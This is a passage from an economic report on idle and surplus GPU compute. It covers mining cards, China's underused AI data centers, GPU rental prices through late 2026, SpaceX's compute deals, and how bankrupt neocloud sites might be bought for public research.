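The model therefore fills 14 of the 8-gigabyte cards before the training software stores any intermediate results. Two H100s could hold it with memory left over.

Splitting a model across 14 cards would require fast links between them, which mining rigs lacked. Mining didn't need fast links because each card received a small puzzle, computed an answer independently and sent it back. Most of Ethereum's computing power came from computers with about six GPUs. Miners commonly attached each card through a single connection that carries at most about one gigabyte a second in each direction, compared with about 450 gigabytes a second for the links inside an H100 server.

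If a lab instead put a complete small model, with 400 million parameters, on every card, the cards would have to combine their corrections after each training step. Each card's corrections come to 0.8 gigabytes. Sending them once takes about two thousandths of a second inside an H100 server, almost a second inside a mining rig, and more than a minute over a home Internet line of 100 megabits a second. Labs can send less data or send it less often, but a warehouse of mining rigs was still far from a tightly connected cluster, meaning many GPUs on a network fast enough for one training run.

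The cards were better suited to jobs that fit on a single card. An 8-gigabyte card can run a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter, or train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes, three times as much. A student could do useful research on the inner workings of small models with a second-hand card bought at 60 percent off.

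### Mining firms that moved into AI

Large miners had more options than hobbyists. Kiffer and colleagues report that the mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE switched their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing, though both reported major losses. Hut 8 had spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, enough for 20,000 to 60,000 cards by McDonald's estimate.

CoreWeave was by far the most successful of the former miners. Its founders, former commodity traders, set it up in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum on GPUs. It took its present name in 2019 and began renting GPUs to other companies, so it already had a cloud business when Ethereum mining ended. It built its AI business mainly on new Nvidia data-center chips, largely with borrowed money. Mining probably helped it most by giving its staff experience in running large numbers of GPUs and finding cheap power for them.

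The surplus of gaming cards did little to relieve the shortage of data-center GPUs that followed. In 2023, millions of used cards were on the market, but AI companies were waiting for a different kind of chip. Kiffer and colleagues wrote that year that demand from AI had already reversed the gloomy forecasts for GPU makers.

A change in Ethereum's rules idled roughly 20 million GPUs, mostly gaming cards, by removing the income that justified running them. Five months later, at least 12 percent of the computing power was being used to mine other coins. A few hosting firms put their cards to work on AI, and an unknown number went to gamers and other second-hand buyers. Academic groups may also have bought some cheaply, but the only evidence is the fall in prices, because there is no record of where former mining cards ended up.

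### China's building boom

In 2021 the Chinese government announced Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project to put data centers in western provinces, where energy is cheap, to serve eastern cities. After ChatGPT appeared, builders rushed to add AI chips. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* counts more than 500 new data-center projects announced between late 2023 and early 2024. State investment rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents that Reuters reviewed (Malay Mail, 2025).

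The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that experts were warning of a glut by October 2024. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review wrote that many of the new buildings stood empty. She had spoken to contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes her report, including a claim from Chinese news outlets that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. Chen also reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. That is a fall from about $4.25 to $1.77 per GPU-hour, and the lower price is still roughly three times the floor of 50 to 60 cents calculated earlier.

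### How much stood idle

"Up to 80 percent" is an upper limit and covers only new capacity, but later estimates for the whole country are not much better. Four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that data centers were using about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) cites an average of about 30 percent from the research arm of Inspur, a server maker.

Huxiu also gives the most concrete estimate, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. In 2025, China's AI data centers could supply about 3.8 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one hour on one AI chip), and users took up 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. The unused 2.4 billion would be enough to run about 274,000 chips nonstop for a year.

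Not all of that unused capacity was available to new users. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes between chips that are installed in racks, chips allocated to a customer and chips doing useful work. Customers may already have been paying for some of the unused hours, as the companies in VentureBeat's survey were. Some of the early figures didn't measure GPU use. The Star quotes a use rate of less than 5 percent, which refers to ordinary processors in privately held servers.

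### Why customers stayed away

Local governments had reasons to build data centers that had little to do with customers. Huxiu explains that officials are judged on money invested, racks installed and total computing capacity, while companies care about how reliably a cluster runs and the cost of each answer from a model. A project manager told Reuters that investors also expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the capacity. When the buyers didn't appear, local governments grew more cautious. Reuters counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

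Poor network connections and a lack of nearby staff may have put off customers of data centers in western China more than distance did, though distance is a common explanation. The government wanted signals to reach users within 20 milliseconds by 2025, and many western sites missed the target. But light takes only about 33 milliseconds to travel through fiber from Urumqi, in the far west, to Shanghai and back. That delay matters to a high-speed trader, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice it, and a researcher running an experiment overnight could use a chip anywhere in the country.

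The chips were a bigger obstacle. Many centers mixed Nvidia products with Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend, which need different software. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* quotes a July 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese AI chips deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones. A server with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produced between a sixth and a third as much text per day as one with Nvidia's H800. Renting such a machine could be a poor bargain even at a low hourly price, especially for a small research group with nobody to rewrite its software.

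Demand had also shifted from training models to running them. Sixth Tone attributes the shift to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model matched a leading OpenAI model at a fraction of the computing cost. Of 144 companies that registered language models with the Chinese authorities in 2024, only about 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training when Sixth Tone's article appeared. The others had mostly turned to adapting existing models. Running models for customers involves many small jobs close to big cities, but the new centers had been planned for large training runs.

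This is a plausible account of 2025, but cheaper models did not reduce the need for compute for long. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026, rapidly rising use of models and AI agents was causing shortages of advanced capacity. Lower- and mid-tier capacity was still underused, which Liang blames on incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand.

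### The plan to pool the surplus

Beijing responded with a plan to sell spare capacity through a single state-run cloud. In 2025, Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with China's three state telecom companies to connect data centers across the country. Chen Yili, an engineer at the academy that later counted the card-hours, told a conference that users would only need to state how much computing power and network capacity they wanted, without having to know which chips they were using. His slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide.

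Pooling computing power is harder than pooling electricity. Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's, and two half-empty data centers linked together are still too slow for one large training run. A shared cloud would work best for small, independent jobs, which are what many researchers need.

China had already tried something similar for science with C2NET, a national computing network led by Peng Cheng Laboratory, which belongs to the Shenzhen government. South China Morning Post's *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces* describes C2NET as part of an effort to secure enough computing power for the country's research and technological progress.

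The state planning agency also tried to slow construction. It reviewed the whole sector, banned local governments from small computing projects and, according to one of Reuters's sources, wanted proof of a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use for new projects. But construction continued, and by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centers in use and almost 400 under construction or planned, according to Huxiu.

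### Surplus and shortage in late 2026

Zheng said at a conference in Shanghai in November 2026 that the real problem was surplus and shortage existing at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. He said that training needs large clusters, while running models takes smaller units. Capacity is scarce at busy hours and idle at others, with no cheaper off-peak rate to even out demand. Places with cheap power lack customers, who are concentrated where power is short.

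Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, challenge what they call the lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, second only to the United States. They agree that vacancy is high and that developers compete hard on price, but they found that AI companies have filled suitable buildings very quickly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the capacity. According to their estimates, reported by UDN, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei would together hold about 13.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than half of what China had by September.

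Some of the empty space counted in the vacancy rate never held any chips, so researchers could not run experiments there. Goldman Sachs found that customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. Huxiu estimates that China's leading chipmaker could produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million, and US export controls limit imports. One western site had filled less than 20 percent of a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips.

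Rents in autumn 2026 also point to a shortage of the chips customers wanted. The table uses quotes from the price-reporting firm SMM and converts them at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, assuming eight chips per server and 730 hours per month. The H20 is an Nvidia chip designed for sale in China, and the RTX 5090 is a gaming card.

| Server | Yuan per month | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H20, 141 GB, asking price | 54,500 | 1.39 |
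| H20, 96 GB, new bookings | 46,000 | 1.18 |
| H20, 96 GB, existing annual contracts | 39,000 | 1.00 |
| Huawei 910B2, a customer's budget for a three-year lease | 20,000 | 0.51 |
| RTX 5090, usual market price | 13,500–15,000 | 0.35–0.38 |

New H20 bookings cost 18 percent more than existing contracts in the same region, which would be odd in a general glut. Many research groups could afford the Huawei and RTX 5090 rents, but the software problem would remain, and gaming cards still lack the fast links of a training server.

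Chinese AI companies went abroad for much of the computing power they could not find at home. Huxiu puts total investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds. The companies probably would not have done this if the idle capacity in China had suited their work.

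China left 2.4 billion card-hours unused in 2025, and there is little sign that researchers benefited from the spare capacity. The clearest case of free access is a new data center in Zhengzhou that, according to Sixth Tone, reportedly gave computing vouchers to local tech firms. C2NET may have served some academic groups, but Huxiu wrote in September 2026 that China's traditional research institutes lack the money, compute and organization to keep up with model development.

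China's idle capacity consisted of underused AI chips, many of them lower-grade, and data halls with few chips in them. Local governments had built data centers to meet official targets, often in the wrong places and with chips that customers found hard to use. Large technology companies took the best capacity, local firms received some of the rest at low prices or free, and much of the capacity still had no users in late 2026.

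## GPU rental prices from 2023 to December 2026

GPU rents outside China changed direction three times between 2023 and December 2026. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the height of the first rush for GPUs and about $2 by October 2024. Rents climbed steeply in 2026, when AI companies ran short of compute, and some rents began to fall in November. Those were mostly rents for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. The H100 and H200 belong to the previous generation, Hopper.

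### Spot prices and contract prices

Most GPU rentals, by value, are under contracts with private terms. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) sorts the market by rental length. Short-term customers rent by the hour or for up to three months, and often get whatever capacity is left over from longer contracts. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years and rent whole clusters, often of 24,000 GPUs or more.

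Sellers of hourly capacity usually keep their listed prices fixed for a long time and then change them in one jump, while the number of GPUs rented rises and falls in between. A listed price can therefore stay flat even as customers rent the last free servers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells price data and also helps AI companies find GPUs, tries to get around this by asking more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about contract prices. Firms such as Ornn and Silicon Data track hourly rates instead.

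Availability can matter as much as price for short-term rentals, such as when a small research group wants a server for a few weeks.

### From $8 to $2

The first H100s arrived in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* puts the initial rent at about $4.70 an hour, with customers in a hurry paying over $8. Nvidia's marketing had projected $4 an hour for four years. By the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. In August, H100s auctioned for a few days or weeks rented for $1 to $2 an hour, and by October seven resale markets were renting them out for less than $2 an hour.

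Cheah runs Featherless AI, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, so his business benefits from cheap GPUs and from his advice to rent instead of buying. His explanation of the fall is still the most detailed one from the time, and it starts with the contracts that startups signed in 2023. Founders needed a trained model to show investors before the next funding round, and the wait for H100s reached six months or more. To skip the queue, they committed to three to five years at over $4 an hour, typically paying at least half in advance. Once a startup had trained its model, or given up on training one, it no longer needed the GPUs it had already paid for. It could recover some of the money by reselling the time, and it had reason to undercut the main providers because an unsold hour earned nothing.

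Meanwhile, fewer companies were training base models, the general-purpose models that developers build from scratch. Meta and others had released open-weight models good enough that a small company could rarely justify making its own. It could instead fine-tune one of theirs, training it a little further on data for a particular task. According to Cheah, fine-tuning usually takes one eight-GPU server and seldom more than four, while training even a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 16 or more servers. He estimated that more than 50 H100 clusters of at least 16 servers existed, but that fewer than 50 teams worldwide could need one at any one time.

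More capacity also arrived as H100s ordered in 2023 were delivered late, after many of the customers had changed their plans. The biggest AI developers moved from rented clusters to their own. Companies that only wanted to run models could use cheaper chips, including former crypto-mining cards. Cheah says these cards reached the cloud market and could handle models of under 10 billion parameters.

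His figures also show roughly how far owners were from covering their costs. He put the cost of buying and installing an H100 at $50,000 or more and assumed that its rent would gradually halve over five years. On those assumptions, an owner had to start at $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market, and lost money if the starting rent was below $1.65. At $2, a new H100 made money, but less than the stock market would have. Rents in the cheapest auctions of August 2024 were below the break-even point, so some of that capacity was surplus in the sense used here. In many cases, though, the loss fell on a startup that had prepaid the owner for the GPUs.

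Cheah expected cheap H100s to help hobbyists, developers and engineers who wanted to run and adapt open models. H100s stayed cheap for more than a year. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model, SemiAnalysis still described a buyers' market, with about 100 GPU clouds competing for mostly the same customers. The release had raised H200 rents only briefly. The price of one-year H100 contracts reached its low in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour, just above Cheah's break-even point.

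### The shortage of 2026

By March 2026 the same one-year contract cost $2.35, almost 40 percent more. Most people in the market had expected older chips to get cheaper as Blackwell servers arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. But AI agents were using far more compute than chatbots had, image and video generators were popular, and customers were running more open models. Servers were also scarcer than expected. Memory prices had risen so sharply that server makers raised their own prices, and some GPU clouds delayed or abandoned new clusters.

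By then customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis found that buyers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, and that some tenants were splitting up their clusters and subletting them. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free up compute for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

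Small customers had particular trouble renting GPUs. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. A university group that could pay for one server for a month could have been turned away at any price it could afford, and that would not have shown up in the index of one-year contracts.

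Hourly rates rose later than contract rates. On Ornn's index, H100 and B200 prices fell during the first quarter to about 23 percent below their January level, according to the Russian news item *Nvidia*. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200 then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The price gap between the B200 and the H200 widened from 28 cents to $1.80 over the same period, which implies that the H200 rented for about $2.03 in early March and $3.15 in mid-April.

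iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives rates from Silicon Data for the year to early August. H100s had gone from just under $2 to nearly $3, and B200s from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. The rise for the B200 looks small only because Silicon Data had it near $5 in January, more than double Ornn's price in March. Any percentage for 2026 therefore depends heavily on whose index it comes from.

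The most widely quoted percentages come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published Ornn's figures in late October. According to Asianet Newsable, H200 rents had risen by 160 percent since January, B200 rents by 120 percent and H100 rents by 35 percent. Even the A100, by then six years old, cost more than at the start of the year. The article in *Nvidia* gives increases of 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100. These figures may come from a misreading of the chart, because Asianet Newsable gives 9 to 143 percent as the range of the gap between actual rents and what they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years.

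Prices rose unevenly. The H200's rental price jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then recovered. By mid-September the market was so tight that one neocloud's note to its customers moved share prices across the industry (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Climbs 6%, Nebius Jumps 10% as GPU Rental Rates Head Higher*).

### SpaceX's price cut

SpaceX became a large supplier of rented GPUs in 2026, after taking over Elon Musk's AI business. According to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, internal documents indicated that the business had used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data center the previous year. Compute rentals grew to more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Its largest customer is Anthropic, which was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

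On 25 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its spot price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the note the next day. The site also reported that Anthropic might not renew its contract for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX had begun offering those GPUs to other customers at about $5 an hour, starting no sooner than early 2027. Earlier in November, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the company's agreement with SpaceX would not extend past the second quarter of 2027.

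Musk denied that Anthropic was leaving and said the company had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give up old H200s while renting more of the newest chips. Another 10 gigawatts would be over three times the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts that SpaceX expected to have in total by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), so SpaceX would have to build more capacity first. Neither company has confirmed that the H200 contract will lapse, as CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) points out.

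The 50,000 H200s are a small part of the business between SpaceX and Anthropic. Rented around the clock at $5 an hour each, they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what Anthropic was due to pay at the December rate. SpaceX's $5 asking price was close to the going rate rather than a clearance price. An H200 cost about $2.03 an hour on Ornn's index in early March. If it cost at least that in January, a rise of 160 percent would put it at $5.28 or more by late October.

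The cut in Blackwell prices is harder to interpret. New Street Research, an analyst firm that CafeF cites, thinks SpaceX was only moving small customers toward the prices that Anthropic and Google already paid. Google's contract supports this. Google pays about $920 million a month for around 110,000 GPUs, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. That is $11.46 per GPU-hour over a 730-hour month, and robonomics also gets about $11.50 in *SpaceX*. Small customers had been paying a third more than Google, and after the cut they paid about the same.

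That explains the new price but not its timing. On 20 October Musk had told investors that SpaceX was "hounded relentlessly by every hyperscaler" for more compute. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a bearish newsletter, argues that nobody discounts a product that buyers are competing for. He has a point about the small clusters, since a seller that could still fill them at $15 would have had little reason to charge $11. But the discount doesn't show that SpaceX was short of customers for everything else.

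### Falling rents elsewhere

Other sellers besides SpaceX were also charging less. On 30 November the technology news site The Information reported that suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear stocks of GPU servers. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews relayed its figures. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Cheah, who had written about the H100 two years earlier, had just agreed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20 percent below the October average.

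At a fair for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to sell capacity they had already contracted for, much as startups did with their H100s in 2023.

Spot prices fell by less. Ornn's hourly rate for the B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a similar fall followed by a slight rebound. Unless the rate had already dropped sharply in the two weeks before that, renting a B200 still cost about twice as much as in early March.

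The larger figures deserve some caution. The 30 to 40 percent comes from one unnamed executive, and both he and Cheah are buyers, who benefit if other sellers believe that prices are falling. Cheah's 20 percent, though, is a price he actually got. A drop in multi-year rents, if it is widespread, also means more than a drop in hourly ones, because an owner who accepts lower rent for five years presumably doesn't expect the shortage to return soon. CafeF adds that spare capacity had appeared in parts of Asia after new US export rules, so some of the pressure on prices may have had little to do with demand for AI.

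### Small clusters and tightly connected ones

Musk's explanation on 28 November was that the market had split, with deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer getting cheaper and tightly connected clusters getting more expensive, in some cases by a lot. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) notes that the increase applies to clusters with the strong links that training needs, not to every large deployment.

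Small lots of GPUs can become plentiful while large clusters stay scarce. An owner can always divide a large cluster among small tenants, but nobody can combine small leftover lots into a cluster for large training runs, which need a fast shared network.

Mixing chip types causes a similar problem, because the faster chips in a training run have to wait for the slower ones. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX covered all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs of several types. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the mixture made the site unsuitable for training Musk's own models. Anthropic rented it mainly to run Claude for its users, which involves many separate requests, so it doesn't matter much if some servers answer faster than others.

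Cheah had predicted the split in 2024. He expected big H100 clusters with InfiniBand, a fast network, to keep renting for $2.90 or more, while servers on ordinary Ethernet got cheaper. He also expected a cluster of 512 servers to cost more per GPU than one of 16. More recently, SemiAnalysis estimated that customers pay up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for large-scale compute that is available soon. At $3 per GPU-hour, a gigawatt would cost about $12 billion a year. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI developers can afford the premium because selling access to their models could bring in over $100 billion per gigawatt.

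Musk's claim about SpaceX's average rent is weaker evidence. He was selling large clusters at the time, so he had an interest in describing them as scarce. An average can also rise without any price increasing, if a growing share of the GPUs are new ones on expensive contracts. SpaceX was completing its deliveries to Anthropic that winter, which may have had this effect.

Almost any academic or nonprofit group needs few enough GPUs to rent at the lower price for small lots. Renting 5,000 GPUs, enough to fill 625 eight-GPU servers, would cost $36 million for 30 days at $10 per GPU-hour. A group that needs one server loses nothing by renting a small lot, because the server includes the fast links between its GPUs. As long as small lots rent for less per GPU than large clusters, falling rents help such a group more than they help a newcomer who wants to train a large model from scratch.

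### What a server costs for a month

A common unit for a small research project is one eight-GPU server for 30 days:

*8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 5,760 GPU-hours*

The month costs $28,800 at $5 per GPU-hour and $11,520 at $2. The table uses the same calculation for the prices above, ignoring storage costs and any minimum order.

| Price | Per GPU-hour | Server for 30 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
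| H100, 2023 peak | $8.00 | $46,080 | Cheah |
| H100, start of 2024 | $2.85 | $16,416 | Cheah |
| H100, October 2024 | $2.00 | $11,520 | Cheah |
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $9,792 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $13,536 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, August 2026 (upper figure) | $3.00 | $17,280 | iXBT |
| H200, SpaceX offer for 2027 | $5.00 | $28,800 | IT之家 |
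| Blackwell, SpaceX small cluster, before the cut | $15.00–15.50 | $86,400–89,280 | IT之家 |
| Blackwell, SpaceX small cluster, after the cut | $10.00–12.00 | $57,600–69,120 | IT之家 |

The fall in rental prices in 2023–24 helped small groups much more than anything that happened in November 2026. It cut the monthly cost of renting an H100 server by about three quarters. SpaceX's price cut saves a customer at least $17,000 a month, but its cheapest Blackwell server still costs about five times as much as an H100 server did in October 2024. A Blackwell chip does more work per hour, which narrows the gap for a group that can keep it busy. Groups without enough work for one would do better with an H100 or an A100, but the price cuts reported in November were for newer chips.

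A low price in the table also doesn't mean that servers were available. In March 2026 one-year H100 contracts were at $2.35, a rate many grants could cover for a month or two, but hardly any sellers had an H100 to rent. If the sellers at the November trading fair were typical, small groups may have gained more from being able to find a server again than from the lower price.

### A correction so far

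Rents in November still covered the full cost of the chips, so the market was not in surplus. Zeoli puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.49 an hour spread over six years, or $2.03 over four. In mid-September an H100 rented for $2.75 an hour, and SpaceX wanted $5 for older H200s.

The fall in spot prices was also ordinary for the year. The B200 rate fell 8.8 percent, less than it fell in the first quarter and less than the H200 rate fell after May. Rents recovered after both of those declines, so this one is better described as a correction.

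The margin is thinner than it appears from the $5 offers. If H100 rents fell by the 30 to 40 percent that one executive reported for newer chips, they would drop from $2.75 to between $1.65 and $1.93. An owner who expected the chip to last only four years would then not recover its cost.

Spending had not collapsed either. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to International Business Times' *'I Tried to Warn You All'* (2026). The neocloud Nebius planned to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. It lowered its 2026 revenue forecast because other companies were late in providing data-center space, according to International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026).

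Investors were still worried about debt. CoreWeave earned $207 million from its operations in the third quarter and owed $846 million in interest. A company in that position can fail even when all its GPUs are rented. If lenders lent less, rents might rise at first, because neoclouds would install fewer new chips while customers kept using the old ones. Rents would fall only if customers also cut back, or if companies such as SpaceX kept building with their own money.

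It is too early to say whether the correction will turn into a surplus, but SpaceX's contracts will probably provide some of the first evidence. Google can cancel its contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, and Anthropic can do the same from early 2027. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the clause would let either company leave if it found cheaper compute. SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If its customers leave while that capacity is arriving, SpaceX will have to find tenants for far more than 50,000 H200s.

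## Proposals to turn bankrupt data centers into public research compute

A neocloud that owes more in interest than it earns from its operations, as CoreWeave did in the third quarter of 2026, depends on lenders to keep refinancing its debts. If they refuse, it can enter bankruptcy while its servers are still running, and the court and creditors then decide who gets the servers. Ramzanali wants governments to buy such sites cheaply and give researchers computing time there.

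### Loans against GPUs

In a GPU-backed loan, the borrower pledges its chips, usually along with a customer's contract to rent them. The borrower typically sets up a separate company to own the chips and hold the contract, and the customer's payments go toward the loan first. CoreWeave has borrowed this way repeatedly since 2023. *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, uses one of CoreWeave's loans, for $7.5 billion, as its example of a GPU-backed loan.

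These loans have become much cheaper for CoreWeave. In 2023 it paid about 8.7 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, published by a venture capital firm. It paid 2.25 points above the benchmark on a later loan with an investment-grade rating, meaning rating agencies thought default unlikely. For every $1 billion borrowed, the annual cost above the benchmark fell from about $87 million to $22.5 million.

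The low rates mostly reflect lenders' confidence in the borrowers' customers rather than in GPUs as collateral. They go to borrowers with a contract from an investment-grade company, so the lender is relying on that company to pay. A small neocloud without such a customer still gets quotes of 8 to 9 points, about what CoreWeave paid at the start. Wing gives the example of a four-year contract for 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 per GPU-hour, worth $117 million. An unrated borrower that has to put down 25 to 30 percent would need about $30 million in cash before the cluster started running.

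Without a strong customer, the lender depends on what the chips can earn or sell for. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, warned in November 2025 that GPUs would probably soon lose value as collateral (Naked Capitalism, *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side*, 2025). He was early, since the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent over the following months. But his underlying worry, which he also discussed with PREA, an association of real estate investors, was that the debts and the assets run on different schedules, and a year of higher rents doesn't fix that.

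Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, makes the same argument with rental prices. Spot rents for the H100 fell about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Suppose a lender had advanced 80 percent of the price of an H100 at the start of that period, to be repaid evenly over five years. After two years the borrower would still owe 48 percent of the original price. If the chip's resale value had fallen as fast as its rent, the chip would be worth 43 percent of that price, and selling it would not cover the remaining debt.

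Many borrowers will need new loans before they have paid off the old ones. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) says that sites then under construction would need refinancing in three to five years, when credit may be scarcer. CoreWeave had less time, because nearly a third of its debt fell due in 2026.

By October 2026 investors were openly worried. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many young cloud companies the market, and Nvidia, could support. Elon Musk wrote that month that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies whose only business is AI data centers. He expected most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge. Feeley treats this as confirmation of his argument, but Musk has a conflict of interest. SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and had just borrowed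 $40 billion for GPUs, so it gains if customers and lenders expect its rivals to fail.

### From default to sale

A neocloud can default by missing a payment or by breaking another condition of the loan, such as a minimum value for the collateral. The lender can then demand full repayment or try to take the GPUs. Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over how to value the collateral and over margin calls (demands for more cash or collateral when the pledged asset loses value). Lenders often prefer to give the borrower more time, especially if the GPUs still earn more than they cost to run.

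If talks fail, the company can file under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law meant for businesses that hope to keep operating. The filing temporarily stops creditors from seizing the GPUs. The company can keep renting them out while it renegotiates its debts, or it can sell a site with the court's approval, usually at auction. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at an antitrust think tank, argues in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that this process is slow but good enough for technology companies. Unlike a bank, a neocloud has no depositors whose money would be locked up for months or years if its assets were frozen.

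The buyer of a bankrupt data center might have to wait for a court to decide who owned the chips. According to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, creditors and trustees can ask a court to reverse transfers that the company made while it was insolvent, treat a supposed sale of assets as a loan, or merge separate legal entities so that their creditors share the losses. This matters because so much data-center debt sits in separate entities. Meta's site in Louisiana, for example, has about $27 billion of debt in an entity called Beignet.

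The main lender can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. A lender owed $30 million can bid up to that amount without paying anything, then take over the site and hire someone to run it. A university or government agency therefore has to offer more than the lender thinks it could earn by keeping the servers running.

The strongest outside bidders may want the site more than the chips, since a well-located data center with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, according to *AI Compute Financings*, a report by the credit-rating agency KBRA. Feeley expects companies with investment-grade ratings and their own power to buy the failed neoclouds' sites at a discount and value the GPUs like leftover stock. If such a buyer removed the H100s to make room for newer chips, researchers would lose a working cluster, though they might be able to buy some of its servers second-hand.

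### What a running cluster is worth

Keeping an H100 running costs 50 to 60 cents an hour, by the earlier estimate. The table uses 55 cents to show how much 1,000 H100s could earn above running costs over three years at different rents, if customers rented them around the clock. A buyer should pay no more than this for the chips, and less after allowing for interest and unrented servers.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Highest sensible price for 1,000 H100s | Cost of running them for three years | Price plus running cost |
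|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | $3.9 million | $14.5 million | $18.4 million |
| $1.20 | $17.1 million | $14.5 million | $31.5 million |
| $2.00 | $38.1 million | $14.5 million | $52.6 million |

The last column also shows the cost of renting the same 1,000 GPUs for three years, so a government that paid the highest sensible price would save nothing compared with renting. A low auction price is mostly a sign that bidders expect low rents, which would be available to everyone.

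Buying would still beat renting in some cases, such as a credit squeeze. At a rent of $1.20, an H100 earns about $5,700 a year above its running cost. A neocloud that borrows at 13 percent should value three years of that income at about $13,400, but a government that borrows at 4 percent should value it at about $15,800. The government could therefore outbid the neocloud by up to 18 percent without losing money. Private bidders who cannot borrow at all would offer even less than the neocloud.

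An owner is also protected if rents recover. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the hourly price per GPU of one-year H100 contracts rose by 65 cents, which would add $5.7 million a year to the cost of renting 1,000 GPUs. An owner also still has the machines when supply is short, as in March 2026, when half the suppliers had nothing to rent out. But a government that buys before rents have finished falling will have overpaid.

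### Ramzanali's public cloud

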